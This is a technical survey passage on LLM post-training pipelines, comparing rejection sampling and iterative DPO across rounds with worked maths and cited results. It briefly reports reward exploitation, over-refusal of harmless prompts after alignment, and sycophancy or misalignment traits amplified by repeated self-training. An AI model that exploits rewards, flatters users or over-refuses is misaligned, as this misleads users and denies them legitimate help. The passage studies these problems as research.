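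Three more reports describe on-policy distillation. *GLM-5* (2026) applies it at the end to recover abilities that earlier stages weakened. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to merge an "agentic" expert with an "alignment" expert, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) applies it before RL.

Some developers use preference rewards only late in training, or not at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026) orders its RL stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit the reward, so the preference reward comes last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) avoids this risk by training only on tasks that a program can check. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, by contrast, human preferences guided every round.

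In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), RL mainly improved reasoning and instruction following, and later preference training with DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 12.1 points for the 8B model and 33.5 for the 70B model. But the 70B model's average response grew from 253 to 495 tokens after offline DPO, so longer answers may account for part of its gain. Over the alignment stages, both models also refused far more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, which AlpacaEval scores alone would not have shown.

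### Where rejection sampling now stands

In the table, "fine-tuning" means supervised training on example responses.

| Report | Disclosed stages, in order |
|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Fine-tuning, DPO, RL |
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | Fine-tuning, partly on successes from trial RL runs; RL |
| *GLM-5* | Fine-tuning, RL for reasoning and agentic tasks, general RL, on-policy distillation |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Fine-tuning, RL |
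| *DeepSeek-V4* | Fine-tuning and RL for each specialist, on-policy distillation |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | RL, fine-tuning on rejection-sampled responses, RL |
| *WEFT* | Fine-tuning on rejection-sampled sequences, RL |
| *Rufus-Air* | Fine-tuning, several RL stages, RLHF |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | Fine-tuning, on-policy distillation, RL |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Fine-tuning, RL, DPO, alignment with a written charter |
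| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Fine-tuning and RL for each of two experts, on-policy distillation |

Unlike the pipelines for Llama 2's first versions, none of these ends with rejection sampling. Where the reports disclose its use, rejection sampling supplies fine-tuning data, and RL then starts from the fine-tuned model.

We can only infer how common rejection sampling is elsewhere, because generating responses and keeping the correct ones is such an ordinary way to prepare data that a developer might not mention it. DeepSeek-V4's account of post-training doesn't name rejection sampling, but it also doesn't explain where the specialists' fine-tuning data came from. Similarity between recipes is also weak evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the larger Qwen 3 models mirrored R1's recipe, but the outline of Qwen3 in *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a "fusion" stage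 where R1 has rejection sampling. These reports mostly cover models with public weights, so they reveal little about how developers train closed models.

The reports also don't establish which order of stages is best. *Rufus-Air* says that its order worked, but acknowledges that it wasn't shown to be optimal and that no single set of benchmarks covered every stage. Released intermediate checkpoints help outsiders fill such gaps. *Represented but misread* (2026) used them to follow OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 stage by stage. Even with checkpoints, each stage starts from the result of the one before, so its measured gain might be quite different elsewhere in the order.

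## Why the gap widens or narrows with more rounds

The gap between two methods can change over several rounds even if neither is better at learning from preferences. One method may move the policy further in each round, run out of varied responses sooner, exploit the reward model's errors, damage the model's other abilities, or use more data. Several of these causes can produce the same plot of score against round, so distinguishing them requires other measurements.

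### Distance moved per round

Two idealised methods start from the same policy and use the same fixed, accurate reward model. In each round, the first perfectly imitates the best of four sampled responses. The second solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, as iterative DPO would if training were perfect, so it multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Its new policy then becomes both the sampler and the reference model for the next round.

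Suppose the starting policy's scores are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations from its mean. Their density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, and reweighting gives

$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta}=e^{1/(2\beta^2)}\,e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2}.$$

The factor in front doesn't depend on $r$, so rescaling removes it. This leaves the same bell curve, moved up by $1/\beta$. Its width hasn't changed, so the next round moves it up by the same amount. At $\beta=1$, the first three rounds give means of 1, 2 and 3. Moving the bell curve by $m$ gives it a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ from the original, so the divergences are 0.5, 2 and 4.5 nats.

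| After round | Best-of-4: mean score | Reweighting: mean score | Lead of reweighting | Reweighting at best-of-4's KL | Lead at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.18 |

The gap widens quickly when plotted by round. After three rounds, best-of-4 has moved 3.17 nats and reweighting has moved 4.5. If reweighting stopped at 3.17 nats, its mean reward would be $\sqrt{2\times3.17}=2.52$, only 0.18 above best-of-4, so most of the 0.66 gap after three rounds comes from reweighting having moved farther. Reweighting keeps a small lead at equal KL because it is, by construction, the policy with the highest average reward for its divergence.

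The result depends on which reference model is used in each round. If the reference remains the original policy, the exact solution is the same in every round, so the mean stays at 1 and best-of-4 leads by 1.34 after three rounds. If the reference is halfway between the original and latest policies in log-probability, the means are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approach 2 with more rounds. Whether iterative DPO pulls ahead of rejection sampling or falls behind may therefore depend on the choice of reference, which papers sometimes don't report.

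A method that never trains on the rejected responses can make the same steady progress as reweighting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a user picks one of $K$ outputs with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model is trained to imitate only the picks. As $K$ grows, each round approaches exact reweighting at $\beta=1$.

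The same rule achieves less with few samples. It can't multiply any output's probability by more than $K$, and with four samples and normal scores, its first-round gain is below 0.75 standard deviations instead of 1. Part of the difference between the table's columns therefore comes from comparing four samples with an unlimited number.

Real training runs provide some evidence that distance from the starting policy affects the gap. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, RAFT++ outperformed GRPO early in training, when it was also moving away from the starting policy faster.

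### Scores with a ceiling

The pattern changes when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the starting policy is right 30% of the time. Best-of-4 returns a wrong answer only if all four samples are wrong, which has probability $0.7^4=24\%$. This probability falls to $0.7^{16}$ after two perfect rounds and $0.7^{64}$ after three. Reweighting with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$ in each round, from 0.43 to 1.16, 3.17 and 8.61.

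| After round | Best-of-4 | Reweighting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| 2 | 99.7% | 76% | 24 points |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 10 points |

The gap still grows slightly in the second round, then shrinks by more than half because best-of-4 has almost no room left to improve.

This example is as idealised as the previous one, and the choice of $\beta$ determines which method leads. The scores have a standard deviation of only 0.46, so $\beta=1$ is a weaker setting than it was in the previous example. At $\beta=0.46$, reweighting would reach 79%, 97% and 99.7%, close to best-of-4 throughout. At either setting, the gap in accuracy must close as both methods approach 100%.

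Whether the gap widens or narrows also depends on how it is measured. Between the second and third rounds, the error rate falls from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 8 billion for best-of-4, and from 24% to 10% for reweighting. The gap in accuracy narrows, while the ratio between the error rates grows enormously. Win rates against a fixed opponent also cannot exceed 100%, so a narrowing gap between two high win rates is weak evidence that the methods are becoming equally good.

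Scores can be near their ceiling on part of a test even when the average is not. On the easiest third of Chaudhry's problems, the untrained model already scored 92%, and every one-round rejection sampling and GRPO policy finished between 92% and 97%. Large gaps remained on the hardest third. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the best averages were around 56%, so a general ceiling can't explain why RAFT++ and GRPO finished so close together.

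### Loss of variety

Selection can raise the mean score only when responses differ in score. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, best-of-4 raises the mean by $1.03\sigma$ and reweighting raises it by $\sigma^2/\beta$. If the policy becomes repetitive and $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.5, then at $\beta=1$ the next round adds 0.51 with best-of-4 but only 0.25 with reweighting, so best-of-4 begins to catch up. Methods that divide rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, should lose less of their gain as $\sigma$ falls.

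Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming normal scores. When rewards have a maximum $r_*$, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The variance eventually goes to zero, so progress stops. The normal example avoids this only because its scores have no maximum.

In theory, selection removes worse responses without reducing the variety among equally good ones. Ferbach and colleagues show that the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. If only two answers share the highest score, and the original policy produced them 30% and 10% of the time, the final policy produces them 75% and 25% of the time.

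Good answers can still disappear when the number of samples is limited. *RefMix* (2026), a paper on preserving diversity in reward fine-tuning, considers a distinct group of high-reward outputs with total probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $N$ samples belongs to the group is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is 19% for $p=5\%$ and $N=4$. When none does, training gets no direct example from the group, so its probability falls and later samples are even less likely to include it. At $p=2\%$, the chance that four samples include at least one member of the group is only 8%.

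This probably matters most for solutions specific to one prompt, since the policy can still learn good general behavior from the winning responses to other prompts.

A fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that a policy has lost useful variety, because a more accurate policy has to put less probability on wrong answers. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separates the two effects in a model fine-tuned to play games. For a given accuracy, it calculates the highest possible entropy, which occurs when the model spreads its probability evenly over the best moves and evenly over the rest. With $m$ best moves out of $n$ and an accuracy of $p$, this ceiling is

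$$H_{\max}=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+p\log m+(1-p)\log(n-m).$$

With two best moves out of ten, a policy that chooses uniformly has an accuracy of 20% and an entropy of 2.30 nats. At 90% accuracy, the highest possible entropy is 1.16 nats. A policy with that accuracy and an entropy of 0.5 nats has therefore lost 0.66 nats more than its accuracy requires. In the paper's experiments, most models lost variety in the first few epochs, faster than improvements in accuracy could explain. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so this loss can occur without reinforcement learning.

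Evidence that rejection sampling loses variety faster than GRPO now extends beyond mathematics. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trained agents to use websites, reports that entropy fell from 0.057 to 0.010 with RAFT++ but settled near 0.025 with GRPO. GRPO also performed better. The paper attributes this mainly to GRPO's use of below-average attempts as negative examples, but it didn't test that factor on its own.

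Clipping affected about 0.3% of tokens in both runs, so the paper rules it out as the cause. That is reasonable, but rare clipping can still matter. When Xiong and colleagues removed clipping from RAFT++ but kept its probability ratios, it performed worse than ordinary RAFT.

Loss of variety fits the slowdown in RAFT++ better than any other single cause, because the slowdown began as entropy levelled off at a low value. It fits Chaudhry's GRPO policies less well, because training barely reduced their ability to find a solution in many attempts. Given 64 attempts, they solved about 96% of the first 100 test problems, compared with 98% for the untrained model.

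### When repeated preference training collapses or goes in circles

The reweighting example assumed that each response has a fixed score. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated training in which a response's score depends on what it is compared with. It uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that works directly with the probability of winning a comparison and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula.

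Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$. In round $t$, the comparison responses come from a mixture $\mu_t$, in which the latest policy $\pi_t$ has a share $\lambda$ and a fixed source has the rest. The score of response $i$ is its average win rate against this mixture, $u_t(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)$. The exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(u_t(i)/\beta\big).$$

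The setting $\alpha$ determines how closely the reference model follows the policy. At $\alpha=0$ the original reference stays in place, and at $\alpha=1$ the latest policy replaces it. As elsewhere, $\beta$ is the penalty weight, although Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of that weight.

A case with two responses, A and B, shows how collapse happens. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, A's average win rate is 0.2 higher than B's against any mixture of the two. At $\beta=0.1$, each round therefore makes the policy's log-odds of A 2 higher than the reference's. A policy that starts at 50% and fully renews its reference writes A 88% of the time after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. By then it almost never writes B, although judges still prefer B 30% of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$, the figures are 88%, 95% and 97%, and further rounds bring the policy closer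 to 98%. With a fixed reference, the policy stays at 88%.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for preferences that follow a consistent order and get stronger between responses further apart in it, which includes all Bradley-Terry preferences with distinct scores. At $\alpha=1$, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. For $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ below 1, the top response's probability eventually stays at or above

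$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{\lambda\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big)-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest gap between neighbouring responses in average win rate against the fixed source, multiplied by that source's share, $1-\lambda$. A small penalty or a reference that closely follows the policy therefore leads to near-total concentration. Chen and colleagues also say that more sampling from the latest policy strengthens the effect. The bound only partly supports this, because it contains $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is largest at $\lambda=0.5$ and zero when all comparisons use the latest policy.

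Preferences that form a cycle can cause oscillation instead. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. An equal mix of the three is a fixed point of the update, but the policy won't settle there if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With 70% preferences ($a=0.2$), $\alpha=0.5$ and all comparisons from the latest policy, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below 0.13. At $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold rises to 0.26, and at $\alpha=1$ the policy oscillates at any $\beta$.

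For any set of preferences, training converges to a single policy if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert A\rVert_2<1,$$

where $A$ contains the preference probabilities minus one half, and $\lVert A\rVert_2$, its largest singular value, measures the overall strength of the preferences. For the same cycle at $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta$ above 0.35 guarantees stability. Between 0.13 and 0.35, neither result settles whether every starting policy converges.

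To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings on several attributes. They applied the update 3,000 times to each of the 118 tables with cycles and the 4,924 with strongly ordered preferences. On average, oscillation grew as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased. With ordered preferences, the same changes drove entropy close to zero. In one cyclic example, the policy oscillated both at $\alpha=0.9$ with $\lambda/\beta=0.4$ and at $\alpha=0.45$ with $\lambda/\beta=8$.

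These experiments apply the formula repeatedly to small tables and don't train a language model. The attribute used to compare responses is also chosen at random for each pair, so one comparison might use helpfulness and the next verbosity. This can create cycles that no individual judge would have. The results show how cycles would affect training, but not how common they are in real preferences.

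The theory predicts that if iterative DPO leads another method when its reference model is fully updated each round, the lead will grow until the policy repeats its most likely responses, then level off. Scores that rise and fall over many rounds would suggest cycles. The HH comparisons run for at most three rounds, which is too few to distinguish a cycle from a one-off drop.

### Reward-model drift

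The gap may change because the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. If so, the method that raises the training reward faster should keep its lead on that reward, while its lead on an independent measure of quality shrinks or reverses. Using a reward model trained on fresh comparisons should restore some of the lead in quality.

A reversal requires errors that favour particular kinds of response, because random errors would only shrink the gap. If half the variance in the scores is independent noise, both idealised methods achieve half their measured gain in real quality. The third-round gap would fall from 0.66 to 0.33, but the gap would still widen from round to round.

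*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) similarly concludes that repeated training still reaches the highest expected reward in some cases, despite noisy or adversarial choices. But when the selections run against users' true preferences, the expected reward may oscillate and move away from its maximum. In an experiment on small images, Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier's confidence to select images for the next round of training and saw biases grow.

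The language model evidence for drift is mostly indirect. Wolf and colleagues' retraining results cover only PPO, and the widening advantage that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* claims for its updated reward model could be noise. Zhang and colleagues' reversed labels made the reward model inaccurate from the first round, whereas drift would more likely cause a decline after a good start.

### Accumulated change in the weights

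Training can also change abilities unrelated to the reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran repeated rejection sampling on HH prompts with OpenLLaMA-3B, starting each round from the latest weights. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

Averaging the weights from before and after preference training reduced the damage but also lowered the reward somewhat. It gave a better trade-off than almost every alternative Lin and colleagues tried, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. Their refined version, which averages groups of layers in different proportions, also helped Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, so the damage is not unique to rejection sampling. Zephyr's reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation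 score from 36.6 to 37.2, while its win rate on AlpacaEval stayed about the same or improved slightly.

If the gap narrows because changes to the weights accumulate over rounds, the method that changes the weights more should be the first to get worse at unrelated tasks. Restarting each round from the original weights should prevent much of that decline.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's traits grow stronger when it trains on its own output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing.) Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or a belief in luck. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale of 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points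 in the fourth cycle or later as growth.

| Training in each cycle | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers from the previous model | Original | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Fine-tuning on documents from the previous model | Original | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| The same, on documents | Latest | No significant growth |
| DPO, preferring the previous model's answers to the original model's | Latest | Strong growth for luck and mystical "bliss", moderate for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |
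| The same DPO | Original | Mostly no growth |

Growth under fine-tuning was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated selected cases with new random seeds, and the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the model that first received the trait, it grew in only 1 of 170. In runs where the trait grew, the model usually became less coherent, and some answers ended up as strings of emoji.

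With DPO, by contrast, traits grew over a wide range of settings, and answers often stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. A measure of how many next tokens were plausible rose along with the trait, then dropped in the runs that lost coherence. The early growth therefore happened without a collapse onto a few stock answers, so a policy can change a great deal over several rounds and keep its variety.

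These results don't show that rejection sampling is safe from growing traits, because the fine-tuning didn't use a reward model to select answers and kept the previous model's answers however weakly or strongly they expressed the trait. The DPO runs didn't use a reward model either, but every pair pushed the model towards the latest answers and away from the original ones. Selecting answers by reward would also push fine-tuning in a direction, towards the answers the reward model scores highest. If 10% of a policy's answers flatter the user and a reward model always scores those highest, a policy that perfectly imitated the best of four sampled answers each round would flatter the user in 34% of answers after one round and 81% after two.

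Comparing the two DPO procedures doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated weights, either. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference, so returning to the original weights also restored the original reference. In the reweighting example, a fixed reference is enough to stop progress after one round. A DPO run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original reference would separate the two effects.

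Carrying the weights forward didn't make traits grow when the model only imitated its own documents, so growth seems to also require a consistent push. This suggests that continuing from the latest weights could widen DPO's lead over rejection sampling when the preference labels favour the same features every round. But Wolf and colleagues got their best PPO policies by restarting from the original weights, so accumulating changes across rounds can be harmful when the reward model is flawed.

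### Unequal budgets

The amount of training in a round varies, as the comparisons by Chaudhry and by Zhang and colleagues illustrate. If the training budget explains a gap, the gap should shrink or disappear when results are plotted against responses generated, tokens processed or gradient steps instead of rounds.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that generating the same number of responses for every prompt biases the accepted ones towards easy prompts. If a policy solves one problem 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, keeping every correct response yields, on average, 16 examples of the easy problem for each example of the hard one. The policy needs two samples on the easy problem and 45 on the hard one to have at least a 90% chance of a correct response.

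Keeping only one response per prompt limits this imbalance but doesn't remove it, since the hard problem often has no correct response to keep. A method that gives more weight to rare successes may therefore do better on hard problems even with the same total budget. Sampling more responses to the hard problems could narrow that gap without changing the loss.

Budget differences are the easiest cause to confirm because they follow from the training settings. They don't always fully explain a gap, since GRPO kept its lead when Chaudhry compared methods using equal numbers of samples.

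### A comparison that could separate the causes

A useful experiment would run rejection sampling and iterative DPO for at least six rounds, because three data points can't reliably show whether gains are slowing.

1. Both methods start from the same policy and use the same new prompts in every round. Each generates eight responses per prompt and takes the same number of gradient steps. Researchers tune both equally on validation prompts.
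2. Each method runs with a frozen reward model and with one that researchers retrain before every round. The retrained model learns from all earlier comparisons plus new ones on the current policy's responses. The frozen model gets the same total number of comparisons, all on the starting policy's responses, so that extra data doesn't look like a benefit of retraining.
3. A separate reward model, fixed throughout, scores every policy. Human judges compare the policies from the first, third and sixth rounds.
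4. Researchers save several checkpoints in each round and measure their KL divergence from the starting policy. They plot test scores against round, KL, and the number of responses generated.
5. After each round, they record entropy and the standard deviation of the fixed test model's scores among responses to the same prompt. For tasks with checkable answers, they also compare entropy with the highest value possible at that accuracy.

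The main runs continue from the latest weights and update DPO's reference model. Additional runs change one of these choices at a time, which Roe and colleagues' experiment didn't do. Tests of unrelated skills, such as translation and reading, would reveal damage that the reward doesn't measure.

| Cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Distance per round | The gap widens by round but stays nearly constant at equal KL |
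| Loss of variety | Gains shrink along with the spread of scores, and a higher temperature or more samples restore them |
| Reward-model drift | The gap on the training reward differs increasingly from the gap on the test model and in human judgements, and retraining brings them closer |
| Accumulated change in the weights | Restarting from the original weights, with the same data and reference model, preserves unrelated skills or prevents a late decline |
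| Unequal budgets | The gap changes when researchers equalise samples, gradient steps or renewals |

Comparing scores at equal KL is imperfect because some changes to the policy affect KL but not the reward, so the design also includes plots of scores by round and by number of responses. A gap that widens on all three plots is harder to dismiss as a difference in training strength.

After the first round, the two methods train on different responses because each samples from its own policy. Swapping their data would show how much this matters. In the fourth round, for example, a copy of the rejection sampling policy could train on the winners from DPO's samples, while a copy of the DPO policy trains on pairs from rejection sampling's samples. If rejection sampling catches up when trained on DPO's better samples, it was behind mainly because of the responses its own policy generates. If it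 still falls behind, the loss function is the more likely explanation.

The experiment also needs enough repeated runs. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, independently from round to round, then with five seeds per method the change in the gap between two rounds has a standard error of $2\times0.05/\sqrt{5}\approx0.045$. This is larger than the widening of 0.034 that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* found on its broader test model, so five seeds could not reliably detect a change of that size. Reducing the standard error to half of that widening would take about 35 seeds per method, so a small experiment should focus on conditions where the expected change is much larger.
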